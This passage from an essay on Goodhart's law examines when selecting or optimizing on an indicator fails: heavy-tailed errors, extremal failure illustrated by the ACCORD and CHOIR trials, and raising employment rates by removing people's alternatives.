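Kwa and colleagues prove that this return to the average does not require an exact power law. Their theorem holds when the error is independent of the goal and comes from a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, and the goal's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a certain factor. It also covers a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve, in which the goal is bounded and the error is log-normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations suggested that the goal would rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. The theorem implies that the goal would eventually return to its average even after such a second rise.

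The weight of the error's tail relative to the goal's matters as much as its weight alone. If the goal has the heavier tail, the indicator is an excellent guide among the highest scores. For example, if a few job programmes transform their participants' prospects and the errors stay moderate, a programme with an extraordinary score is probably one of those few.

### "Weak" and "strong" in 2024 and 2025

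The terms "weak" and "strong" have different meanings in these papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is merely useless and strong when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it weak if the goal's expected value stays below its maximum and strong only if it falls to its minimum. They add "benign" for cases where the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum.

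A bounded goal with independent power-law errors is therefore strong by the 2024 definition, because the goal falls from its peak, but weak by the 2025 definition, because it falls no further than its average. The label for the normal case changes from "very weak" to "benign". *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the 2024 terms.

### A rule of thumb for when to stop

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than

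α = √(ρ⁻² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest top-scoring share that a chooser can safely keep is about 49 per cent, so the chooser should discard no more than the lower half. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no social statistic is likely to reach.

These figures hold only when the goal is bounded and the error is independent of the goal, small overall and distributed as a power law. The rule also omits a constant that can make a large difference. In the table's power-law column, the goal improves until the chooser keeps only about 12 per cent, so a ministry that stopped at 49 per cent would miss a large gain.

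If the goal is also heavy-tailed, the rule can be wrong by far more. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the rule would set the limit at one option in 256, but the harm began only at around one in four million. If the errors are independent and normal, there is no such limit. The rule is best read as a warning that a high correlation across all options guarantees nothing about the best few.

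### When the worst options have the largest errors

As long as the error is independent of the goal, selection can't do worse than choosing at random. A better option needs less luck to pass any cut-off, so it is at least as likely to be selected. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier and less technical account of the results of Kwa and colleagues, leaves the proof as an exercise. In the power-law case, the harm is that strong selection loses gains that milder selection would have kept.

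It also concedes that independence is a strong assumption, since ambitious plans tend both to matter more and to be harder to judge. A commenter finds independence implausible for most applications, because people usually worry about indicators that work well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere. For functionings, independence fails whenever a programme raises its score by taking options away from people.

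Dependence between the error and the goal can make the outcome much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where the goal cannot fall below zero and the error has a thicker tail when the goal is lower. Extreme scores then come mostly from the options with the worst goals, and as the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls to zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's overall tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case where the goal has no minimum and its expected value falls without limit. The error in that case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who compared only the averages and variances of errors at good and bad institutions would find nothing wrong.

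Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that dependence between the goal and the error need not be disastrous on its own. If the two are correlated but jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises without limit.

A large error can depend on the option chosen even when nobody cheats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a system that recommends content to a user, and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version with the highest measured score had a real satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence. Its satisfaction score also rises sharply whenever a recommendation almost exactly matches the user's taste, which makes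 large discrepancies likely from the start.

### Ten fabricated clinic reports

Suppose a health ministry wants to expand the busiest of its 1,000 clinics because it believes people near them have the best access to care. The true number of patients a clinic treats in a year is normally distributed, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100. Of these clinics, 990 report the true number, and the other ten each add 600 invented patients. On average, the ten treat as many patients as the rest. The correlation between reported and true numbers is about 0.86, which makes the reports look reliable.

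If the ministry picks the 50 clinics with the highest reports, those clinics will have treated an average of about 1,170 patients each. The top 20 will have treated about 1,130. The top ten will have treated about 1,000, the same as clinics chosen at random, because nearly all of them are fabricators. The best honest clinic reports only about 1,320. If the fabricators all come from the worst tenth of clinics, the top ten will have treated only about 825 patients each.

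A similar reversal can occur without fraud or enormous errors. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, imagine a journal whose referees grade 80 per cent of papers correctly and put the rest two grades too high or too low. Only a tenth of the papers deserve an A−, the highest true grade, while 40 per cent deserve a B+. If the editor publishes the top 5 per cent by the referees' grades, four out of five are overrated B+ papers. If she publishes the top 13 per cent, nine out of 13 deserve the A−. The stricter standard gives a worse journal because B+ papers are so common that, even with a low rate of overrating, they receive most of the top grades.

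### Rates, counts and earnings

Many functioning indicators, including employment, enrolment and vaccination, are rates between 0 and 100 per cent. These rates cannot grow without limit, so theorems about ever higher cut-offs do not strictly apply to them. The bound also limits how much one bad record can change a rate. If a job programme with 50 participants falsely records one of them as employed, its employment rate rises by two percentage points. Average earnings have no such upper limit, and if a clerk enters one participant's salary of 20,000 as 200,000, the programme's average rises by 3,600.

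Earnings, counts of services delivered and gains in test scores are therefore more exposed. Earnings and counts have no obvious ceiling. Test scores have a maximum, but honest gains are usually small enough that fabricated answers can produce far larger ones. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity can be heavy-tailed in practice if its largest values are large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

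A ceiling isn't enough to make selection safe either. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded quantity that varies, there is some independent and unbiased error that makes a stricter cut-off select a worse group. The lower cut-off gives an average close to the best possible, while the higher one gives only the population average. The error in their proof is usually zero but very occasionally enormous. If the ministry's clinics reported vaccination rates with an average of 70 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 points, ten clinics that falsely reported 100 per cent would still come top, since the best honest clinic would have about 96 per cent. The ceiling would protect the ministry only if many clinics truly vaccinated nearly everyone, because the false reports would then be a small minority at the top.

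The same proof technique does not work at the bottom of the ranking. Lagziel and Lehrer show that raising the cut-off never lowers the average quality of the selected options as long as the cut-off stays below the average by at least the largest possible error. An indicator is therefore safer for weeding out very poor options than for finding the single best one.

An agency can also cap the reported numbers. If the ministry treats every report above 1,200 patients as 1,200, about 32 clinics tie for first place, and ten drawn at random from them will have treated an average of about 1,160 patients each, instead of 1,000. But the ministry can then no longer identify a clinic that really treats 1,500. Kwa and colleagues make the same objection to capping the rewards of an AI system that trades stocks, because the cap would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

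Checking the top ten reports by hand would do better still, because the fabrications are there. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if the number of places is fixed, shrinking every error by the same proportion never lowers the average true value of those selected. This holds for any tails and any dependence between error and goal. The proof does not cover a reform that removes small errors and leaves the large ones.

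The result also fails for a fixed cut-off. If a ministry funds every clinic that scores above a set standard, better data may lower the average quality of the funded clinics, because more clinics that only just meet the standard will qualify. With independent normal errors, this can happen only if more than about 80 per cent of clinics truly meet the standard. The ministry would still make fewer serious mistakes.

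### Looking for a heavy tail in the scores

An agency that never observes the goal can still learn something from the scores. Cunningham points to a formula that applies if one part of a sum is normal and independent of the other. If the normal part is the goal, with an average of zero, then

E[G | M = m] = −Var(G) × (slope of log f(m)),

where f(m) is now the frequency of each score. When the scores are normal too, the logarithm of f is a parabola that gets steeper as m rises, so higher scores predict a higher goal. A heavy tail of errors makes the curve flatten out. Wherever it bends upward, a higher score predicts a lower goal.

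Nobody knows whether real freedom is normally distributed. None of these papers measures its tail, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list field studies of heavy tails as future work. Freedom also has no natural unit, so a researcher could find a heavy tail by counting each person's options and a light tail for the same people by taking the logarithm of that count.

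## Extremal failure: scores outside the observed range

Heavy-tailed errors can make the highest scores misleading, but an indicator can also fail there when every measurement is correct. Height is a fair guide to basketball ability among the people coaches usually see. Yet Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have struggled to play at all. A pituitary disorder made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk. The usual link between height and ability didn't apply to him, even though his height was measured correctly.

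### A simplified rule or a different one

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the true relation between indicator and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only in the range they observed. In machine learning, this often happens when a model fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the data. Selection then moves towards values where those terms are large.

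For example, suppose that x extra hours of study a week benefit a pupil by

10x − 0.25x²

points on some scale of what she will later be able to do. A researcher who observes pupils doing between zero and four extra hours will find benefits of 0, 9.75, 19, 27.75 and 36 points. Almost anyone would summarize this as nine points an hour, which predicts 360 points from 40 extra hours. The formula gives zero. The benefit peaks at 20 hours, five times as many as any pupil in the data did.

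The other form is a change in regime, where people may have learned the correct relation for the range they observed, but a different one applies beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of height and wind speed, whose relation changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The change can also be in the instrument, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A school test has the same defect at its maximum mark, since it can't distinguish between pupils who get everything right.

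For employment, the change would come at the point where everyone who wants paid work already has it.

Better data can sometimes reveal the first problem in advance. In the study example, the first extra hour adds 9.75 points and the fourth adds 8.25, so a large enough survey would show that the line bends. But a change in regime may not be visible in the ordinary range. Finding it requires either observing cases beyond the point where the relation changes or having a theory that predicts the change.

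### A boundary that ordinary data do not show

A limit on what is feasible can also break a strong correlation. Suppose that indicator and goal both follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8, but that no feasible option lies more than 5 units from the centre:

M² + G² ≤ 25.

The limit might come from a fixed budget or the number of hours in a day. At an indicator value of 3, the goal could be as high as 4, so the limit hardly matters, and the expected goal is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. At an indicator value of 5, the indicator uses everything the limit allows, so the goal must be 0.

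| Indicator | Expected goal if the usual pattern continued | Highest feasible goal | Expected goal among feasible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit rules out only about one in 5,000 options, so a survey of several hundred job programmes would show a correlation of about 0.8 and no sign of the limit.

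Reaching the bad region by selection alone is very hard. Without the limit, about one draw in 3.5 million would exceed 5. The limit rules out most high-scoring options, so only about one feasible option in 140 million scores above 4.5. The best of a million feasible options typically scores about 4.2, and its expected goal is 2.4. That is a little below the peak of 2.7 but about twice that of the best of ten.

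So a chooser who samples from existing options loses little in this example, even with a very large sample. But an optimizer that can build new options can create one with an indicator value of 5. It would then get only an average value of the goal, even though some options with lower indicator values are much better.

### Blood sugar in type 2 diabetes

Medicine has better evidence on extreme targets than social policy does, because doctors can randomly assign patients to different targets and compare death rates. Death is also relevant to real freedom, because it removes all of a person's options.

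Doctors monitor blood sugar in diabetes with a test called HbA1c, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached to it. A high value means that blood sugar has been high over the past two or three months. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite an estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in HbA1c was associated with a 14 per cent fall in deaths from all causes. This gave reason to hope that bringing patients' HbA1c close to normal would save more lives.

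Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) tested this in the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*. They enrolled 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or a high risk of it. The patients were 62 years old on average and had a median HbA1c of 8.1 per cent. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6 per cent in a randomly chosen half of the patients and 7.0 to 7.9 per cent in the other half. After a year, the medians were 6.4 per cent in the first group and 7.5 per cent in the second.

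In the intensive group, 257 patients died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 per cent higher in the intensive group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the earlier pattern had held, the 1.1-point gap in HbA1c should have meant about 15 per cent fewer deaths in that group. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

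The trial's main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes. It occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. More patients in the intensive group needed help for episodes of low blood sugar, and more gained over 10 kilograms.

### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

People with chronic kidney disease often become anaemic because their kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors can replace the hormone with a drug such as epoetin alfa and track the result by measuring haemoglobin. In observational studies, patients with haemoglobin of about 11 to 13 grams per decilitre lived longer and felt better than those with 9 to 10 (Strippoli 2010, *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events*).

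*Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, in which doctors gave the drug to 1,432 patients. They aimed for a haemoglobin level of 13.5 in 715 patients and 11.3 in the other 717. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the higher group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower group (hazard ratio 1.34, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups, so the higher target exposed patients to more risk with no apparent benefit.

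Both trials ended early and both confidence intervals start just above 1, so the true harm may well be smaller than these ratios suggest. It is also less certain that the higher target in CHOIR raised deaths in particular. *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Teehan and Benz, 2011) reports a hazard ratio of 1.48 for death alone, which was not statistically significant.

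Teehan and Benz also review two similar trials, which had mixed results. In CREATE, which had 603 patients, those with the higher target had more cardiovascular events (58 against 47, a difference that could be due to chance) and needed dialysis sooner, but they reported better general health and physical function. In TREAT, 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease received either a related drug with a target of about 13, or a placebo with the drug only as a rescue treatment. The treated patients needed fewer blood transfusions and had about the same combined rate of death and cardiovascular events, but almost twice as many had a stroke. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* reports that British guidelines lowered the target to between 10 and 12 after these trials.

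### Did the value do the harm, or the treatment?

ACCORD and CHOIR assigned patients target values for an indicator, and doctors with a more ambitious target prescribed more treatment. Patients in the intensive groups therefore differed from the others in both their indicator values and the amount of treatment they received. Either difference could have caused their deaths, so the trials don't prove that extreme values of an indicator are dangerous.

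Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* that, within ACCORD's intensive group, each extra percentage point of average HbA1c went with a 66 per cent higher risk of death. If low blood sugar itself had caused the deaths, the patients with the lowest values should have died most often. The intensive group appeared to do worse than the standard group only among patients whose average stayed above 7 per cent. The average was still 7 per cent or higher at about 40 per cent of visits in the intensive group, and 6 per cent or lower at only 4 per cent of visits.

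The pattern in CHOIR was similar. Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, found no added risk from the higher target among patients who reached their assigned target, but high doses of epoetin-α were associated with more deaths and cardiovascular events. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* adds that none of the randomized trials had linked a higher haemoglobin level to more deaths among patients with the same target.

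These comparisons suggest that the treatment caused the harm, but they have a serious weakness. The trials assigned targets at random, but which patients reached them was not random. Frail patients may respond poorly to a drug, receive more of it for that reason, and die sooner regardless of treatment. Riddle and colleagues planned their analysis only after the trial had begun and ask readers to interpret it cautiously. Szczech and colleagues adjusted for other differences between patients and still couldn't show that larger doses explained the risk of the higher target.

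Another comparison is with people who have the extreme value without treatment. In *Association between haemoglobin A1c and all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, a Korean study with a median follow-up of almost 16 years, people with HbA1c below 5 per cent had a 74 per cent higher risk of death than those between 5.5 and 5.9. This might mean that very low values are harmful, or only that some illnesses lower HbA1c. Either way, it doesn't explain ACCORD very well, because the intensive group's median of 6.4 was above the range in which low values looked dangerous. A small minority of dialysis patients keep high haemoglobin levels without the drug, and after adjustment for their other illnesses, they seem to die about as often as other patients on dialysis.

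*Cardiovascular Outcomes with Tirzepatide versus Dulaglutide in Type 2 Diabetes* (Nicholls, Pavo and colleagues, 2025) compared two newer diabetes drugs in 13,299 patients who also had cardiovascular disease. Tirzepatide reduced HbA1c by about 0.8 points more than dulaglutide, and 8.6 per cent of the patients taking it died, compared with 10.2 per cent of those taking dulaglutide, according to a summary by Diabetes on the Net, which calls the result on deaths exploratory. The gap in HbA1c was nearly as large as the one in ACCORD, but here the group with the lower value had fewer deaths. This weakens the case that lower HbA1c itself caused the additional deaths in ACCORD, though the patients on tirzepatide also lost more weight and the trial did not compare HbA1c targets.

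The kind of patient also matters. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that in an older British trial, overweight patients who took the drug metformin had a 36 per cent lower risk of death than those on conventional treatment. Patients in that trial had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, whereas those in ACCORD had lived with it for a median of ten years. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* mentions such differences between patients as an explanation for the trials' conflicting results.

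The cleanest test would randomly assign patients to doses instead of haemoglobin targets. Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues (2017) tried this with dialysis patients in Italy in *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia*, assigning one group to 4,000 units of epoetin a week and the other to 18,000. They planned to enrol 2,104 patients but enrolled only 656. The protocol told doctors to change the dose whenever a patient's haemoglobin left the range from 9.5 to 12.5, and within a year the average doses had moved to about 8,800 and 10,300 units and both groups had the same average haemoglobin. The hazard ratio for death and cardiovascular events was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.37, which is compatible with large effects in either direction. Saglimbene and colleagues concluded that haemoglobin targets may be so entrenched that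 such a trial is no longer possible.

The treatment seems the more likely cause of harm in both trials, perhaps mainly in patients who responded badly to it. Koulouridis, Alfayez and colleagues (2013), in *Dose of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents and adverse outcomes in CKD*, also found signs across many trials that higher doses raise mortality whatever the haemoglobin level, though they could not adjust for differences between patients. The mechanism is still uncertain. One possible cause in ACCORD is severe low blood sugar, a brief event that an average over months can hide. But *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* notes that later analyses identified other predictors of death, including a high HbA1c at the start of the trial and nerve damage.

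If the treatment did the harm, ACCORD and CHOIR are at least partly causal failures, like the drugs that improve a marker and raise deaths even at ordinary doses. They still support a warning about strong optimization, because doctors used more treatment to reach a target far from where these patients' bodies tended to settle than a milder target would have required. The remedy for harmful extreme values is to avoid them however they arise. But if the treatment is to blame, a patient who reaches a normal value easily has little to fear from it, and doctors should watch for patients who need more and more of the drug.

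### Employment rates in poor countries

Some of the world's highest employment rates are in countries where few people can afford to be out of work. According to recent estimates from the International Labour Organization, more than four in five people aged 15 and over have work in Madagascar, one of the world's poorest countries, compared with about three in five in the United States and fewer than half in Italy.

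*Unemployment and Development* (Feng, Lagakos and Rauch, 2018) compares household surveys from countries at all income levels and finds that unemployment is higher in richer countries. Almost all of the difference comes from people with little education. Among highly educated workers, unemployment has no clear relation to national income. In the paper's model, less educated people in poor countries mostly work for themselves in traditional occupations, which they can enter without searching for a job. As a country develops, more of them look for work with modern employers, and more generous unemployment benefits help them keep looking.

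People who count as unemployed in official statistics need something to live on while they look for work. A street trader who can't go a week without income has to keep working, so she counts as employed. A rising employment rate may therefore indicate, over part of its range, that more people can find the work they want, but some of the highest rates reflect a lack of alternatives.

High employment rates can have other causes too. Nearly nine in ten adults in Qatar work, largely because most of them are migrants who came to work. More than seven in ten adults work in Iceland, a rich country with a generous welfare state. An employment rate of 80 per cent is therefore weak evidence about freedom unless one knows why it is so high.

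These comparisons between countries are limited as evidence about optimization. Madagascar did not reach its present employment rate by pursuing it as a target. An Italian government that tried to raise its own rate could help many people who want jobs before there were none left to help, and Italy would not come to resemble Madagascar in the process. The figures do show that a pattern observed at middling rates can't be assumed to hold at the top of the scale.

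### Very long study hours

Test scores are harder to push to extremes than study hours. The OECD's PISA survey tests 15-year-olds and asks them about their lives. In 2015, pupils in the four Chinese regions that took part (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong) reported studying about 57 hours a week, including school, homework and tutoring, compared with about 36 in Finland.

| | Hours of study a week | Average science score | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 |
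|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese regions | 57 | 518 | 6.8 |
| Finland | 36 | 531 | 7.9 |

This evidence is correlational. The two places differ in income, exams and how pupils answer questions about happiness. Long hours may also be a response to low scores, because pupils who fall behind often get extra lessons. So we can't tell from the figures whether the additional 21 hours raised Chinese pupils' scores or made the pupils less satisfied. The figures do show that a country can get high scores without such long hours.

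Life satisfaction does not measure freedom either, as Sen's objection to measures of happiness implies. Study hours may be more informative. A pupil who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and 57 hours of study take up about half of them. That leaves her less time now for friends, sport or reading for pleasure, though the study may open a university place to her later. To judge whether the trade is worth it, we would need to know how much the last ten or twenty hours add. If one city capped evening tutoring and its neighbour did not, comparing their pupils would give much better evidence on that than any comparison of countries.

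In this comparison, the hours are extreme but the average scores are not, since Finland scores higher with far fewer hours. Similarly, in ACCORD, an HbA1c of 6.4 per cent is not unusual in the general population, but these patients needed an unusual amount of treatment to reach it. An official who checks only whether the indicator stays within its familiar range could miss both cases.

### When an indicator can be pushed to its limit

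The argument against maximizing functionings assumes that a strong optimizer will push an indicator outside its observed range and that the link between the indicator and freedom changes there. Either assumption can hold for an indicator without the other.

An optimizer that can intervene may still not reach the extremes. In ACCORD, doctors could choose drugs freely and still rarely got a patient's average down to 6 per cent. A more capable optimizer might have succeeded, with results that we can't predict from the trial.

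An indicator value outside the observed range may be harmless. If a country eliminated a disease that had always killed some of its people, its death rate from that disease would reach a new low, but the link between survival and freedom would not have to change. The second assumption, that the link changes at such values, needs a specific reason to hold, such as a fixed amount of time, a harmful dose, or a point at which everyone who wants the functioning already has it.

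Neither assumption holds for child survival. In several rich countries, about 997 or 998 of every thousand newborns live to age five. The scale stops at a thousand, so no optimizer can push the indicator far beyond what whole countries have already reached. Higher survival also means more freedom at every point on the scale, because a child who dies can't do anything, and no family is worse off because its neighbours' children live. Governments have reached these rates by familiar means, such as vaccines, clean water and skilled midwives.

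Many countries have taught nearly everyone to read, and adults who can read are still free not to. Test scores in general differ from basic literacy because a pupil can always spend another hour trying to outscore the next one.

The ceiling protects these indicators only from extreme values. To save the last few children, an optimizer might still use methods that could take freedom away, such as compulsory treatment, while survival stayed between 997 and 1,000.

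## When a higher score comes from removing choices

An optimizer can raise an indicator of functioning by making the functioning harder to refuse, as compulsory treatment does. This works wherever some people would otherwise refuse. Once everyone who wants a job has one, it may be the main way left to raise the employment rate, and a further rise would then mean less freedom rather than more.

### The argument for reversal

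The argument has four premises:

1. Some people who have good options would decline the functioning.
2. Each person who declines it lowers the indicator.
3. Once everyone who wants the functioning has it, the indicator can rise further only if some of the others stop declining.
4. The way to make them stop is to take away their alternatives.

If all four are true, then past a certain rate an optimizer raises the indicator by making people less free.

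In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 85 would take paid work if everyone had good alternatives, such as a pension, a student grant or enough support to look after a relative, and 15 would decline. At the moment 60 people have a job they would choose, and 25 want one but can't find it. An official told to raise the employment rate could attract employers, open nurseries and run more buses until 85 people have work. This would give 25 people a new option without taking any away from anyone else. To reach 97 per cent, the official would need 12 of the 15 who would decline, and ending their grants and pensions would leave most of them little choice but to work.

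In symbols, let w be the share of people who would choose the functioning if they had good alternatives. Let a be the share of those people who have it on acceptable terms. Everyone else would either decline it or can't get it on acceptable terms, and c is the share of them who have it only because their alternatives are gone. Then

M = wa + (1 − wa)c.

New options raise a, and coercion raises c. Once a reaches one, only coercion can raise the indicator above w. In the town, w is 0.85 and a starts at about 0.71. If a rises to one, c must be 0.8 for the rate to reach 97 per cent. If a stays at 0.71, coercion alone can raise the rate to 85 per cent, with c at about 0.63.

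| What the official does | People in a job they would choose | People who work only because their alternatives are gone | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Creates acceptable jobs | 85 | 0 | 85% |
| Creates acceptable jobs, then closes alternatives | 85 | 12 | 97% |
| Only closes alternatives | 60 | 25 | 85% |

The loss of freedom in the third row goes beyond the 12 people who work against their wishes. Abolishing a carer's allowance removes it for everyone, including people who would never have claimed it. In standard economics, those people would be no worse off. Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that economists usually judge the range of things a consumer can afford only by the one she picks. If every other item vanished from the shops, they would count her as just as well off.

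Sen objects that her freedom would change even if her well-being stayed the same. He treats three questions as separate: how free a person is, how much her freedom contributes to her well-being, and how much it should count in judging a society. A woman who likes her job is freer if she could leave it to nurse her father than if she couldn't.

The step from 85 to 97 per cent therefore reduces freedom, but it is less clear whether the town is worse off than when it began. Twenty-five people gained a job they wanted, and a hundred lost the option of living without one. Sen suggests that deliberate interference with someone's freedom may deserve special weight even when overall freedom is much the same. That would count against the last 12 points, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

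### Better jobs instead of fewer alternatives

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people who decline the jobs on offer haven't declined every possible job. Wolff and de Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, describe an unemployed single mother with no savings who turns down a menial, badly paid, full-time job some distance from home because she wants to take her young children to school and look after them in the holidays. She might well accept a part-time job near the school. An optimizer that created such a job would raise the employment rate above 85 per cent and give her an option she lacked. So w depends on the quality of the jobs available, and the town has no fixed employment rate at which freedom must start to fall.

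The town could also raise its employment rate without reducing anyone's freedom. Official statistics count anyone who worked for even one hour in the reference period as employed, so the town could offer every student, carer and pensioner one well-paid hour of work a week. Employment might reach 97 per cent while people's lives stayed much as they were, and the rate would then be a poor measure of their freedom.

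Raising the employment rate by improving jobs gets more expensive as the rate rises, because the people still declining work tend to have the strongest reasons. A man nursing his dying wife may refuse any wage an employer could afford. An optimizer with a limited budget will probably reach a point where it removes people's alternatives to work because that costs less than improving jobs, unless it has some reason not to. The fourth premise is more plausible as a claim about the cheapest way to raise the rate than about the only way.

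### Changing what people want

An optimizer could also raise employment by changing people's minds, leaving the jobs and the alternatives as they are. Suppose years of advertising persuade 12 of the 15 that only paid work deserves respect. They take jobs and say they are glad to. Everyone can still decline, so if capability means what a person could achieve if she chose to, nobody has become less free. Yet most people would object to an official who raised employment this way.

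Capability scholars have long studied a related problem, adapted preferences. People living in deprivation may cope by lowering their expectations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in describing Sen's case against measuring well-being by satisfaction. Sen's best-known illustration is a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people there.

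Adapted preferences make w uncertain. A woman may decline paid work because her family has taught her since childhood that respectable women stay at home. If so, she may have less freedom than her refusal suggests, and treating her as missing something, as the employment rate does, could be more accurate than accepting her own answer. But an official under pressure to raise the rate has a motive to treat every refusal as adapted, including those of people who have thought hard about the decision.

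Nor is every attempt to change what people want suspect, since teachers do it every day. Notes for a course at Pomona College, *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), suggest that education usually corrects malformed preferences, and that this may be acceptable because it happens mainly to children. Adults are a harder case. Sen's usual phrase is that people should be free to live in ways they "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports three readings of it by Khader and Kosko:

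- a person has reason to value something if she has herself reasoned that it is valuable;
- she has reason to value it if she would do so after proper reflection or public debate;
- she has reason to value it if it is valuable, whatever she thinks.

The advertising campaign could pass on the first reading, if the 12 people reasoned their way to its conclusion. It would probably fail on the second, because an official who controls what people hear can't claim that they would have reached the same view in an open debate. The result on the third depends on whether paid work is better for them than what they were doing. An optimizer that could reshape preferences would therefore need a rule for how it may do so, and counting people's options would not supply one.

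### Coercion below the 85 per cent mark

An official can remove people's alternatives at any employment rate, although the argument for reversal places the danger beyond the point where everyone who wants work has it. Suppose that creating one acceptable job costs 20,000 a year, while ending one person's benefit saves 8,000. An official judged only on the employment rate and the budget would cut benefits first, even when the employment rate is 60 per cent. In the last row of the table, 25 people take jobs they would have refused if they had a good alternative. The employment rate is 85 per cent, the same as in the town where all 85 workers have jobs they would choose.

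Governments that cut the benefits of people who refuse jobs do so at ordinary employment rates. Below w, this is a causal failure, because cutting benefits raises the employment rate without giving anyone more options. Above w, it is also an extremal failure, because new jobs of the existing kinds no longer raise the rate. Strong optimization makes coercion more likely because it uses up the better methods, but coercion can also happen under mild optimization.

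Poverty can have the same effect without any official stepping in, as in poor countries where few people can afford to be out of work. Wolff and de Shalit retell Sen's example of the honey gatherers of the Sundarbans, a forest in Bangladesh and West Bengal where tigers kill fifty or more of them in some years. The gatherers risk their lives for this work because their families need to eat. Wolff and de Shalit call this inverse cross-category risk, meaning that a person secures one functioning by endangering another. Someone who loses her benefit may do the same on a smaller scale by taking a night shift and leaving her children alone.

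### Soviet laws against "parasitism"

The Soviet Union made it an offence to live without working. On 4 May 1961 the Russian republic, the largest in the union, issued a decree against people who avoided "socially useful work". Offenders could be banished to a designated place for two to five years, made to work there and have their property confiscated, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law Against Parasites*. The decree also covered people who lived on rent or on profits from private assets.

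Ordinary people helped enforce the Soviet decree against "parasites". Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Anti-Parasite Law* describes how meetings outside the courts could banish people, as the courts could. Workplace collectives issued some of these sentences. The analyst Boris Bruk notes that the government presented the decree as a response to "multiple requests of the workers". In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced Joseph Brodsky, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1987, to five years of exile and labour. He had been writing and translating poetry, which the judge did not accept as work. He served about a year and a half.

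The law never clearly defined parasitism. The Glasgow doctoral thesis *Soviet society and law* argues that the authorities wanted it vague so that they could use it against people who were socially, politically or economically inconvenient. The vagueness also confused the officials who had to apply the law. Enforcement was often lax, and the state never managed to eliminate parasitism.

The rules on parasitism also changed several times. *“Article 209”, Aug ’75*, in the underground Soviet dissident bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, recorded a 1975 reform that replaced resolutions from 1970 and released people sentenced under one of the older articles from further punishment. Parasitism remained a crime until the last year of the Soviet Union.

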